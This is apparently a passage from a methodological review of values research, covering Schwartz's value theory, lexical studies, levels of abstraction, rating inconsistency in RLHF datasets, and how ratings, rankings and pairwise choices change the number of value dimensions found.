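Schwartz had changed the number before, when he and Wolfgang Bilsky sorted the 36 values that Rokeach thought irreducible into seven types: enjoyment, achievement, restrictive conformity, security, prosocial values, maturity and self-direction. Saris and colleagues recount that Schwartz and Bilsky used a technique that maps items as points, placing items that people answer alike close together. The analyst then draws boundaries around groups of points. The map depends more on the rank order of the correlations than on their size, so it can show groups even when all the correlations are weak, as Rokeach had meant them to be. Rokeach's conclusion and the seven types can therefore both fit the same answers.

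Schwartz's list grew from ten values to nineteen because of a trade-off in how he wrote his items. He wanted them to cover every part of a value's definition, so he made the items for each value diverse. Diverse items correlate weakly with each other, and some are closer to a neighbouring value than to their own. Schwartz and colleagues kept the coverage but divided the broad values into narrower ones, so that the items for each value could be similar.

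They looked for possible divisions in the definitions and checked those divisions against maps from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries and against four factor analyses. They divided universalism into tolerance, concern for society and protection of nature. They split self-direction, security, conformity and benevolence into two values each, and power into dominance over people and control of resources. They also separated humility from tradition and added "face", or protecting one's public image, between power and security. They left stimulation, hedonism and achievement undivided.

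The data did not determine every choice about which values to separate. All three factor analyses of the 40 portraits split achievement in two, but neither part matched a distinction in the theory, so Schwartz and colleagues kept achievement as one value. The portraits could not separate dependability from caring, the two parts of benevolence, but the researchers thought the ideas were different enough to include both, and maps based on the older list of value words supported the split. They did not include health among the nineteen values, although they concluded that it is probably a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures. In 45 percent of the samples that used the value words, the health item was far from the security items.

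The older questionnaire could not have produced all nineteen values, whoever answered it. None of its 40 portraits describes concern for one's public image, and the only one that touches on dependability mixes it with devotion to close friends. Tolerance and control of resources have one portrait each. The other fifteen values have two or more each. Saris and colleagues also arrived at fifteen, but the match may be a coincidence, since the 40 portraits also tend to divide achievement.

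To measure the nineteen values, Schwartz and colleagues wrote or adapted 57 single-sentence items, three for each value, and gave them to 15 samples in ten countries. The first model did not fit well enough, so they dropped nine items and moved one about loyalty from dependability to caring. On a standard index where 0.90 counts as acceptable, fit then rose from 0.869 to 0.915 in the samples that used a six-point scale, and it reached 0.892 in those that used an eleven-point scale. When they mapped the 48 remaining items separately for each sample, an average of 17.8 values had a region of their own, although a region could include one stray item from another value.

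These results are strong evidence that researchers can tell the nineteen values apart with these items in many places, but weaker evidence that people have nineteen values, because the researchers chose the final items using the same people's answers and gave each value two or three similar sentences. A different theory with 25 well-defined values and three sentences for each might pass the same tests.

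Similar wording is a less likely explanation when values predict something outside the questionnaire. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued the security of society were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict this view. A single measure of security would have missed this difference. They also report that the personality trait of openness correlates with independence of thought but not with independence of action. These findings suggest that the narrower values reflect real differences between people. The immigration result is limited evidence for this, however, because worrying about threats to social order and seeing immigration as harmful may be partly the same opinion.

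### Value words from the dictionary

All of these questionnaires contain only what their designers thought to include. Researchers who take the lexical approach try to avoid this by going through a dictionary and listing every word that could name a value. People then rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, and the researchers use factor analysis or PCA to group the words. They assume that a language has words for whatever its speakers care about.

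Renner (2003), in *Human values*, collected 383 nouns and 299 adjectives from a German dictionary and had 456 people rate them. The nouns produced five factors: balance, intellectualism, conservatism, salvation and profit. The adjectives produced four similar ones, without conservatism. The number of factors therefore changed with the part of speech, but this difference may not be stable. The Austrian research funder FWF describes a sample of 194 people in Renner's project in which nouns and adjectives produced the same five factors: harmony, intellectualism, religiosity, societal adjustment and power. These explained 37 percent of the variance for nouns and 39 percent for adjectives, so they left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

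A dictionary also weights values, because some values have dozens of near-synonyms and others have only a few words, and a group of similar words behaves like a set of near-duplicate items. With 383 nouns and 456 people, the detection threshold for PCA implies that a value whose words correlate with each other at 0.3 needs about five words before an analyst can find it, and many more to be among the five largest factors. The lexical approach removes the theorist's influence on the list, but it lets the vocabulary of a language determine which values look large.

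Comparing languages sharply shortens the lists of value words. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* examined 641 Dutch words and 496 German ones, of which only 168 had a counterpart in the other list. In 2016 Boele de Raad and colleagues added 566 Spanish words, and 139 items were then common to all three countries, between 22 and 28 percent of each list. Values with no close translation could not appear in the shared result, even if they were important to speakers of one language.

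De Raad and colleagues used the 139 shared items to measure five components in each country: self-direction, virtue, pleasure, spirituality, and pride and reputation. They also analysed the three countries jointly and again found five components, but not the same five. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), a comment on their work, Schwartz pointed out that no joint component accounted for as much as 30 percent of the variance in virtue or in pleasure. For five of the fifteen components from the separate countries, no joint component accounted for as much as half of the variance.

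Schwartz also compared the three countries' rankings on these components with their rankings on similar scales by other researchers. The rankings matched perfectly for virtue and for pleasure, which he took as support for those two components. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so one comparison in six would match perfectly by chance. He made eight comparisons, and two matches is close to what chance would produce.

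Each side thinks the other's list leaves something out. De Raad and colleagues considered security overrepresented in Schwartz's theory and beauty underrepresented. Schwartz replied that people put security ahead of almost everything else when they feel threatened, so its near-absence from the lexical results needs explaining. The only word there that referred directly to security was the 43rd item in a component about competence and self-realisation. None of the collaborators he had invited to add values to his own list had mentioned beauty. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) answered him point by point in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, and much of the argument was again about which approach covers the domain better. Neither list can settle that, because a value missing from a list can't show up in the answers to it.

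### Whether agreement between item lists reveals a structure in people

If lists compiled for different reasons lead to the same groups of values, no single designer's choices can explain the agreement. There is some agreement of this kind. When the joint analysis of Dutch, Austrian and Spanish words was extended to seven components, Schwartz recognised six of his own values: power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. He had an interest in finding them, and matching by content leaves room for judgment. Still, the words came from dictionaries rather than his theory, so six matches would be surprising if the groups existed only in his questionnaires.

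Results are more consistent on which values go together than on how many there are. In the German student samples, power and achievement still correlated above 0.5 after Knoppen and Saris had chosen items to separate them, as did the other two pairs. Counts of seven, ten, eleven, fifteen and nineteen divide the same circle differently, so broad and narrow counts can both be correct. Schwartz sees the order of values around the circle as the claim to test. In his comment, he cites a study that found the circle in answers to an Estonian questionnaire based on dictionary words, which is stronger support for the circle than another study with his own items would be.

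Even the order of values around the circle depends somewhat on the items. In the original theory, universalism lies between self-direction and benevolence. Universalism and benevolence had swapped places in about half of the earlier samples that answered the 40 portraits, and in all 15 samples that answered the new items for the nineteen values. Schwartz acknowledges in his comment that items and methods affect the order, though he thinks only slightly. He adds that a sphere is probably more accurate than a circle, and that looking at a sphere from different angles would produce different flat arrangements. If so, two dimensions are not quite enough, and different lists of items may show different sides of a three-dimensional structure.

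Giving the same people both kinds of list would be a more direct test than comparing factor names across studies. Renner's study comes close, because it related the dictionary factors to scores on Schwartz's original survey. The conservatism, salvation and profit factors correlated moderately with Schwartz's values. We would expect high correlations, after allowing for noise, if both lists measured one fixed set of dimensions, and little or no correlation if the dimensions were products of the lists.

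## Choosing the level of abstraction: broad values or specific cases

A questionnaire can ask about related values at different levels of abstraction: how much people care about everyone's welfare, how much they accept those who are different, or whether a company should hire a particular immigrant. The level researchers choose can change how many dimensions they find, but some of the best-known counts come from grouping the same answers more or less finely.

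### How two, four, ten and nineteen fit together

Schwartz's values form a hierarchy in which each level groups the values below it. The table follows one branch.

| Level | Number of values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order values | 4 | Self-transcendence |
| Basic values | 10 | Universalism, part of self-transcendence |
| Narrow values | 19 | Tolerance, part of universalism |

Self-transcendence also includes benevolence. The other higher-order values are self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

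The map on which the values form a circle has two axes. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) describe other axes for the same map, such as personal versus social focus. These give the directions different names without moving any of the values.

If the circle described people's answers exactly, the importance of a value to a person would be

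importance = a × cos θ + b × sin θ,

where θ is the value's angle on the circle, and a and b are the person's positions on the two axes. If a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, two values correlate at the cosine of the angle between them. Ten evenly spaced values are 36 degrees apart, so neighbours would correlate at 0.81. With nineteen values, neighbours would correlate at 0.95. However finely a researcher divided this circle, two numbers per person would reproduce all the answers.

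Two dimensions cannot reproduce the correlations among the eleven values that Beierlein and colleagues measured in Frankfurt students. If eleven values lie on a circle, at least two of them must be within 33 degrees of each other, which means a correlation of at least 0.84, but no two of the students' values correlated above 0.58. Three dimensions might be enough, because eleven points on a sphere can all be more than 60 degrees apart, which would keep every correlation below 0.5. The circle is still a good guide to which values go together, but it doesn't show that people differ in only two ways.

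In *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) tested the whole hierarchy in one model. They used answers from 3,261 people in nine countries to the 48 items that Schwartz and colleagues had kept for the nineteen values. Items load on narrow values, narrow values on basic values, and basic values on the four higher-order ones. There are twelve basic values instead of the original ten, because face and humility don't belong to any of the ten.

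Such a model can support several counts of values. Suppose that every loading between one level of values and the next is 0.8. Tolerance and protection of nature, which are both part of universalism, then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tolerance and caring, which share only the higher-order value of self-transcendence, correlate at 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. An analyst who merges values that correlate above 0.6 ends up with the basic values, and one who merges those above 0.4 ends up with the four higher-order values. Both use the same answers, but they differ on how similar two values must be to count as one.

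The model's fit was borderline, with one index at 0.884, when it should reach 0.90, and another at 0.055, when it should stay below 0.06. Cieciuch and colleagues accepted the model because the first index tends to fall in very complex models even when they are correct. They had also added loadings of achievement on openness to change and of conformity on self-transcendence. The results show that the hierarchy is compatible with the answers, but they are weaker evidence that it is the right one, because the researchers tested no rival hierarchy and Schwartz and colleagues had used the same data to select the items.

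Self-transcendence and self-enhancement, the most strongly opposed values on the circle, had only a small negative correlation, whereas on an exact circle it would be −1. One likely reason is that all the items describe desirable goals, and some people rate all of them higher than other people do. If this overall tendency has variance g, and the part of each rating that depends on the value's position on the circle has variance c, opposite values correlate at (g − c)/(g + c). A small negative correlation would then mean that people differ almost as much in how highly they rate values in general as in which values they prefer.

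Schwartz and Cieciuch provide stronger evidence from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The narrower values within each higher-order value were almost always distinguishable, and all nineteen appeared on the map in the predicted order.

### From values to concrete acts

Even the nineteen values are general. Concrete situations and acts that exemplify a value, such as recycling for protecting the environment, are called instantiations. For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values matter. Around 35 people in each country answered for each of 23 values.

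People thinking about the same value rarely gave the same examples. In Brazil and the United Kingdom, at least half of the people asked about a value gave the same example in only seven cases per country. No example reached that level in India, where many answers were hard to interpret. When asked about protecting the environment, 62 percent of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 percent of Indians.

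In a second study, Brazilian and British students agreed much more when they were shown the examples and asked which of six values fitted each one best. The intended value was clearly the most common choice for 94 of 138 examples in Brazil and 110 of 137 in the United Kingdom. People therefore differed mainly in which acts came to mind, and less in which acts they recognised as expressing a value. In one of a few striking exceptions, 84 percent of Brazilians chose self-discipline for "living your own life and not following the crowd", while 83 percent of Britons chose freedom. Schwartz's theory places these two values on opposing sides of the circle.

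A broad value can also separate into more than one dimension when people disagree about specific cases. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. The two were slightly negatively correlated in Turkey but positively correlated in most other European countries. A questionnaire with only general questions about equality would not show this difference.

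How a value relates to a concrete act depends on what people believe about the act. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) measured the values of 1,724 people and then had them read about an immigrant applying for an IT job. One version described the discrimination he had faced, while another mentioned accusations of sexual harassment instead. With each additional point on concern for society, attitudes to hiring him rose by 0.46 points in the first version and fell by 0.32 in the second. The direction also reversed in two other scenarios, about sharing a ride with a stranger and taking a training course, but the effects were smaller. The harassment accusation is a new fact, so the two hiring versions differed in more than wording. These reversals show that an item's loading on a value, including its sign, can depend on details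 that an abstract question leaves out.

Differences in people's beliefs can add a dimension, although a reversed loading does not. Suppose people vary in how much they value the environment, and half believe electric cars help it while the other half believe they harm it. Environmentalists in the first half like electric cars, and those in the second half dislike them. Across the whole sample, attitudes to electric cars are then uncorrelated with valuing the environment. Several questions about electric cars would form their own dimension, although only one value is involved. Answers about specific cases tend to depend on more such beliefs than answers about abstract values do.

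### Thinking abstractly about the same act

Psychologists have also kept the act the same and changed how abstractly people think about it. Many of these experiments draw on construal level theory. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman say that people tend to represent distant events by "a few abstract features" and near events by more concrete details. If people judge distant events by fewer features, those judgments might also have fewer dimensions. An experiment in *Temporal-Processing-Fit Effect* hints at this, since people used fewer, broader categories for objects they would need in the distant future, but sorting objects is quite different from judging what matters.

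Most of the experiments measure how well values predict judgments. In one experiment in *When values matter* (2009), people's values matched their intentions better when they thought of a behaviour more abstractly and planned it for a more distant time. Torelli and Kaikati reported the same year that people acted and judged in line with their values when they thought abstractly about their actions, but not when they thought concretely. *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about that finding, argues that concrete choices can be explained just as well, but by different preferences. On this view, a weaker link to the measured values does not mean that concrete judgments have less structure. One of those other preferences may be material self-interest, which *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* predicts will matter more in political judgments about the near future.

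Concrete examples can strengthen the influence of a value if they are typical. In four experiments reported in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), people divided points between groups. They were more egalitarian after thinking about a typical example of equality than after thinking about an atypical one or only being reminded of the value. Discrimination against women was a typical example, and discrimination against left-handed people was an atypical one. Ponizovskiy and colleagues report that participants considered both equally unfair.

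A framing effect can change answers without changing the number of dimensions. In *Moral Mind-Sets*, abstract thinking increased people's preference for the moral concerns of harm and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity. If everyone's ratings shifted by the same amount, subtracting the averages would remove the effect. An effect that depends on a person's values could instead spread people further apart on an existing dimension, making it easier to detect. For example, in *Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events*, people said they would act more altruistically in the distant future than in the near future, and the size of the difference depended on how strongly they held moral values.

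Concrete framing could therefore lower the number of dimensions found as well as raise it. For example, a study might have 40 items and 100 respondents, with ten items reflecting one value and noise of variance 1 in each answer. If those items load at 0.5 when people think abstractly, the value's eigenvalue is 10 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, well above the detection threshold of 1.63. If the loadings fall to 0.2 when people think concretely, the eigenvalue is 1.4 and the analyst misses the value. People would still hold it, but it would affect their answers too little to be detected.

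### One person's judgments within a theme

Ratings of AI systems raise a similar problem, because developers often group specific cases under broad themes such as privacy. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how much one person's judgments vary within such a theme. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models on human judgments, usually through a reward model. The researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They assigned the requests to 36 themes, keeping only labels that three language models agreed on.

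For each person and each theme with at least five rated requests, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from the same person.

A ratio near 0 means that the person rates everything in the theme about the same, while a ratio of 1 means that the ratings vary as much as they would for randomly selected requests. On average the ratio was significantly below 1, but the researchers' statistical model gave a baseline of 0.87, so grouping requests by theme reduced the variance by only about 13 percent.

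Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a high ratio may mean people have no stable preference or make one up on the spot. But requests within a theme can also differ in substance, so a person can rate them differently without being inconsistent. Of two requests about school records, the one about how a school shares grades received an average rating of 28, and the one about which personal details it keeps received 51.

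The ratio cannot tell these explanations apart. Imagine two people who rate four requests about privacy and rate them again two weeks later:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, first time | 10 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Eva, second time | 15 | 80 | 15 | 90 |
| Femi, first time | 10 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Femi, second time | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 |

Eva and Femi gave identical first ratings, so any measure based only on those ratings must give the same result for both. Only the second round shows that Eva distinguishes between the requests and that Femi's answers are unstable.

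There is some direct evidence that people's ratings are unstable. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35 points. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. The paper's overall figures also leave this unclear because they differ widely. The main text reports that 20 percent of 683 similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, while an appendix reports 55 percent of 43,933.

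Another test is to reword the same request. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests that a single researcher judged equivalent, 71 percent of ratings differed by at most 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But not all the pairs are clearly equivalent. In one pair, the first request is about the degrees of Goldman Sachs's senior executives in general, and the second is about the education of its current chief executive.

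Other results fit either explanation. The inconsistency ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008), and demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. A few careless raters therefore can't be the main cause of the inconsistency. Some themes may cover more varied requests than others, or people may have less settled opinions about some themes.

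The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent raters improves the data if their answers are mostly noise. But if they distinguish more carefully between harmless and harmful requests on the same theme, removing them makes an AI trained on the ratings more restrictive for no good reason.

Asking the same questions again would help to divide the variation within a theme into three parts:

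variance within a theme = differences everyone sees + stable personal differences + fluctuation.

Fluctuation is what changes between occasions. Comparing people then separates the other two parts. Only the stable personal differences add to the between-person dimensions.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items in routine work, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. For research, they suggest repeating 20 to 30 percent after one or two weeks. But repetition has limits. Someone who always reacts to an alarming word will look consistent, so researchers also need to vary the wording. So will someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", even if others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". An answer can also change for a good reason. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective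 and Real-Time Self-Reports* distinguishes value traits, which are stable, from value states, which depend on the values a situation activates.

The researchers also propose checking whether a person answers different items about the same value consistently. They interpret low agreement between the answers as a sign that the person lacks a coherent position, even if each answer is stable over time. But when the answers are stable, it may be more natural to conclude that the items don't measure a single value. Otherwise, whose preferences count as coherent depends on how the researcher grouped the items.

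### A level between values and cases

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, needed a level of abstraction that would work across many situations. For their dataset, Re3Culture, more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Participants also answered questions about realistic situations, such as how to divide a scholarship, and ranked the values that guided their answers.

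The researchers considered Schwartz's basic values too broad for the study. Self-direction, for example, could cover creativity, freedom of choice or privacy, and merging these can conceal why two people reach different judgments. Statements about a single case are too specific to compare across situations. If participants named values in their own words, differences in phrasing or language would look like differences in values. The researchers therefore used "value codes", short, plain principles such as "protecting people's privacy". Each question came with up to 12 relevant codes, and participants could add their own.

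The full list has 396 codes, but they overlap too much to count as separate dimensions. The researchers produced them by grouping more than 544,000 statements of value that language models had generated, many while role-playing members of different cultures. For 47 percent of the statements, the best-fitting code was only slightly closer than the next best. Four of the 50 most common codes are "being honest and transparent", "being honest while staying tactful", "being honest to build trust" and "acting with honesty and integrity". We cannot tell from the list alone whether some people care about tact and others about trust.

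Participants' questionnaire answers barely predicted how they ranked values in a particular situation. For a pair of Schwartz's ten values, the answers correctly predicted which one a participant would rank higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This suggests that specific judgments depend on much more than general priorities, but measurement error probably also lowered the figure. The questionnaire has only two or three items per value, and a language model had to translate the codes into Schwartz's values. Without knowing the size of the error, we can't tell from this result how much people's priorities really change.

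Priorities also varied with the topic. On average, conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and social justice, and well below it in questions about personal life choices. One fixed ranking therefore can't describe a person's judgments in every situation. These shifts don't show that people differ from one another, because they could occur even if everyone ranked the values identically within each topic. Rankings were most similar when they came from participants of the same culture and concerned the same topic, which suggests that priorities carry over to related situations better than to unrelated ones.

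### Separating abstraction from the choice of items

Asking more abstract questions can by itself reduce the number of dimensions found. Suppose people's views on gender equality and income equality both reflect a general commitment to equality, plus something specific to each topic. If people answer an abstract question about equality by averaging the two views, their answers don't show how those views differ. Ten versions of the abstract question would then yield one dimension, while five questions on each topic would yield two.

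We can't tell from the existing studies how large this effect is, because moving from broad values to specific cases usually changes other things too. The cases cover different topics and bring in beliefs about facts, which can add dimensions, and they may produce noisier answers, which can hide dimensions. For example, we can learn almost nothing about abstraction by comparing the nineteen values in a questionnaire with the 396 codes in Re3Culture, because the nineteen come from people's answers and the 396 come from grouping machine-generated statements.

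A fair comparison would ask the same people equal numbers of abstract and specific questions on the same topics, repeat every question, and count only the dimensions that appear both times. If the specific questions still produced more dimensions, the difference in abstraction would be the most likely reason. The choice of cases would still matter, because people think of different acts for the same value. Someone answering an abstract question about protecting the environment may be thinking of putting rubbish in a bin, while the researcher's specific questions are all about flights and home insulation.

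## Choosing the answer format: ratings, rankings, sorting and pairwise choices

People can judge the same values by rating each one, ranking them all, sorting them into piles or choosing between two at a time. Each format records a different part of the judgment, so the number of dimensions found can change even when the items and the people stay the same.

### What ratings keep and rankings discard

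Suppose Gita rates how important it is for a child to have four qualities, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Honesty | Good judgment | Obedience | Neatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita's ratings | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After subtracting her average of 8 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| Her ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hugo gives the same qualities 7, 6, 5 and 2. His average is 5, and subtracting it leaves the same four numbers as Gita's. He would also give the same ranking. Gita's original ratings are higher, but they don't show whether she cares more about all four qualities or just uses higher numbers. Subtracting each person's average, which is called centring, removes the difference in either case. This is separate from subtracting each item's average. A ranking also discards the sizes of the gaps, such as the large one between obedience and neatness.

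Some people rate everything higher than others do. This raises the correlations between all the items and can add a general dimension to the ratings. It also complicates comparisons between countries, because the habit of giving high ratings may be more common in some countries than in others.

Centring and ranking have the opposite effect. Every centred row adds up to zero, so anyone who scores above their own average on one item must score below it on at least one other. If k items are otherwise unrelated and vary equally, centring gives them an average correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four items and −0.09 for twelve. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart considered the problem minor for his own list of twelve, but the effect is larger when items are added together. If six items on a list of twelve are about one value and six are about another, a person's total for the first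 six fixes the total for the rest, so the two totals correlate at exactly −1 regardless of who answers.

The number of dimensions changes too. Let s be how much a parent values self-direction in a child, c how much the parent values conformity, and g the parent's tendency to give high ratings. Without noise, and with equally many items of each kind, the formats record:

| | Self-direction items | Conformity items | Dimensions |
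|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | g + s | g + c | 2 |
| Centred ratings | (s − c)/2 | (c − s)/2 | 1 |

If a parent's rating is s + g for self-direction and c + g for conformity, where s, c and g are unrelated and g has twice the variance of each of the others, the two ratings correlate at 0.67. After centring, which subtracts each parent's mean rating from both, they correlate at −1. Parents who value self-direction more would seem to value conformity more in the first analysis and less in the second, although the two values are unrelated.

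### Thirteen qualities in a child

*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared ratings with rankings using an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents judged thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. The sociologist Melvin Kohn had used rankings of these qualities to argue that parents differ along a single dimension, from self-direction to conformity.

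The survey assigned the formats at random. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working paper on the same experiment, analyses responses from 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them. The ranking was partial, in that parents picked only the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the worst of those. The other parents rated each quality on a five-point scale.

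Ratings and rankings put the qualities parents value in almost the same average order, with a correlation of 0.966. In both, honesty came first and "acting as a boy or girl should" came last. But the two formats gave different results for how parents differ from one another. The rankings gave one dimension, with self-direction at one end and conformity at the other. In the ratings, all thirteen qualities correlated positively, and self-direction and conformity formed two factors with a correlation of 0.678, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

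In their published analysis of the ratings, Alwin and Krosnick added a third factor to represent the general tendency to give high ratings. All thirteen qualities had the same loading on it. With this factor included, self-direction and conformity had a weak negative correlation. The experiment can therefore support one, two or three dimensions, depending on the answer format and on whether the analyst counts the general tendency as a dimension.

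Each of these numbers depends partly on the researchers' judgment. The one-factor model of the rankings had a fit index of 0.66, which the working paper itself describes as not very good. The two-factor model of the ratings reached 0.908 but still failed a statistical test, and the researchers kept it mainly because extra factors were no easier to interpret.

The rankings seemed to measure the contrast between self-direction and conformity better than the ratings did. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44 percent of the variance along the ranking dimension, but 27 percent when the same contrast was calculated from the two rating factors. However, the working paper also cites an earlier study of Rokeach's values in which ratings predicted other variables slightly better.

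### What it means to rate everything equally

People may give every item the same high rating to avoid the effort of comparing them. Settling for a good-enough answer in this way is called satisficing, and Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, looked for signs of it in the same survey. Almost 10 percent of respondents gave all thirteen qualities the same rating, and another 11 percent did so for all but one or two. Less educated respondents varied their ratings less, as one would expect if comparing the qualities takes effort. But parents, who presumably care more about the topic, varied their ratings no more than people without children.

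When Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who differentiated least between values in their ratings, the correlation between self-direction and conformity went from −0.12 to as low as −0.47, closer to the result from rankings. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), they took this kind of result as a sign that ranking may be the better method.

The change is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing these people would make the correlation more negative even if everyone had answered carefully. People who value self-direction and conformity equally are more likely to give equal ratings, so those who remain tend to favour one value over the other. For example, if two normally distributed scores correlate at −0.12, dropping the 40 percent of people whose scores are closest together lowers the correlation to about −0.34.

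A high average rating may also be informative. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values*, cite research linking it to optimism, well-being and a sense of direction in life. They also describe how the German sociologist Helmut Klages used ratings instead of Inglehart's rankings and found a group that rankings could not have revealed. Many people, often the largest group, gave high ratings to both traditional values, such as duty, and newer ones, such as self-actualisation.

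Klages's theory describes values with three separate dimensions, whereas Schwartz's arranges them in a circle. Borg and colleagues tested both theories on answers from 3,272 residents of Mannheim to two questionnaires, including the 21 portraits from the European Social Survey. Schwartz's method, which produces a map of the values, gave a similar circle for both questionnaires. Klages's method, which uses factor analysis, recovered his three dimensions from the same portrait answers that had produced a circle, but gave unstable results for the other questionnaire.

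### The same people in both formats

Different people answered the two formats in the 1980 experiment, so it can't show whether an individual's priorities stay the same when the format changes. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, tested this with 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel. They judged seventeen aspects of a job, such as good pay and interesting work, twice, at least two months apart. Some participants ranked both times, some rated both times, and the rest switched from ranking to rating or the reverse. The ranking was again partial, covering only the three most important aspects and the least important one.

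Moors and colleagues sorted people into types instead of placing them on dimensions, and their model accounted for how high or low each person's ratings were overall. Ratings and rankings both produced an "intrinsic" type, who care most about the work itself, and an "extrinsic" type, who care more about things like pay and hours. The rankings produced one other type and the ratings produced two, including one made up of people who rated everything about the same.

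| | Intrinsic type, same again | Extrinsic type, same again |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked, then ranked | 79% | 90% |
| Rated, then rated | 62% | 80% |
| Rated, then ranked | 71% | 71% |

People who switched from rating to ranking stayed in their type about as often as people who rated twice, according to these percentages, which are calculated from the paper's estimates. Much of the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic values is therefore a stable difference between people that appears in either format.

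People who had rated everything about the same were spread across the three ranking types in nearly the same proportions as everyone else. They may have had real priorities that their ratings did not show, or they may have ranked the items arbitrarily because they had to. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) favoured ratings in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, and Moors and colleagues cite them for the concern that a difficult ranking task leads to arbitrary choices. The Dutch respondents also tended to rank items higher when they appeared at certain positions in the list, but the ratings showed no such effect. If some people are more prone to this position effect than others, it could add a dimension unrelated to values.

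### Correcting for the format

Some researchers try to correct for the effects of the answer format. Hino and Imai (2008), in *Ranking vs. Rating*, did so when testing Inglehart's theory that people range from materialists, who put order and economic growth first, to post-materialists, who put free speech and a say in decisions first. In a Japanese election survey, one randomly chosen group ranked Inglehart's twelve national goals and another rated them. Hino and Imai added a general factor to the model of the ratings, as Alwin and Krosnick had done, and used a model of the rankings that allows for the negative correlations that ranking creates. After these corrections, materialism and post-materialism correlated positively in both formats. Hino and Imai conclude that the single dimension running from materialism to post-materialism is an artefact of ranking and of an unsuitable factor analysis.

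That is good evidence that the opposition is not a necessary feature of people's values, but the corrected correlation depends on assumptions. Gita and Hugo give identical rankings, so no analysis of their rankings alone can reveal that one of them rates everything higher. The missing information has to come from assumptions about which items measure which value. The result also doesn't refute Inglehart's defence of ranking. He argued that values are about priorities, and if so, researchers shouldn't be measuring people's overall level of enthusiasm.

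### Choosing between two values at a time

Like rankings, pairwise choices reveal differences between scores but not their overall level. If a person's answers are consistent, the choices among k items reflect at most k − 1 independent differences. This also limits what developers can learn from a reward model trained on such choices.

However, repeated choices can help show whether a person has a preference at all. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, analysed a survey of 1,000 American adults about freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. Respondents saw every possible set of three values and picked the most and least important in each. Each pair of values appeared in three sets, so each respondent chose between them three times. Someone choosing at random would favour the same value all three times in only a quarter of pairs. A few weeks later, the respondents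 ranked all five values.

Jacoby concludes that people build an order of values from their pairwise choices and that a simple ranking represents that order quite accurately. This is some evidence that rankings don't just impose an order on people who have none. But the analysis includes only the 812 people who completed all ten sets, and those who didn't finish may have had less settled priorities.

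Asking about every pair soon becomes impractical, since five values make ten pairs but nineteen make 171. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) describes how to handle long lists by deliberately leaving out some of the comparisons. In a survey experiment on values of liberal democracy, the comparisons took longer than ratings with identical question stems, but they were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that their relationships to other measures were closer to what theory predicts. More reliable answers contain less noise, so a study of the same size could detect weaker dimensions. However, the experiment did not compare the number of dimensions found with each format.

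### When people prefer a middle position

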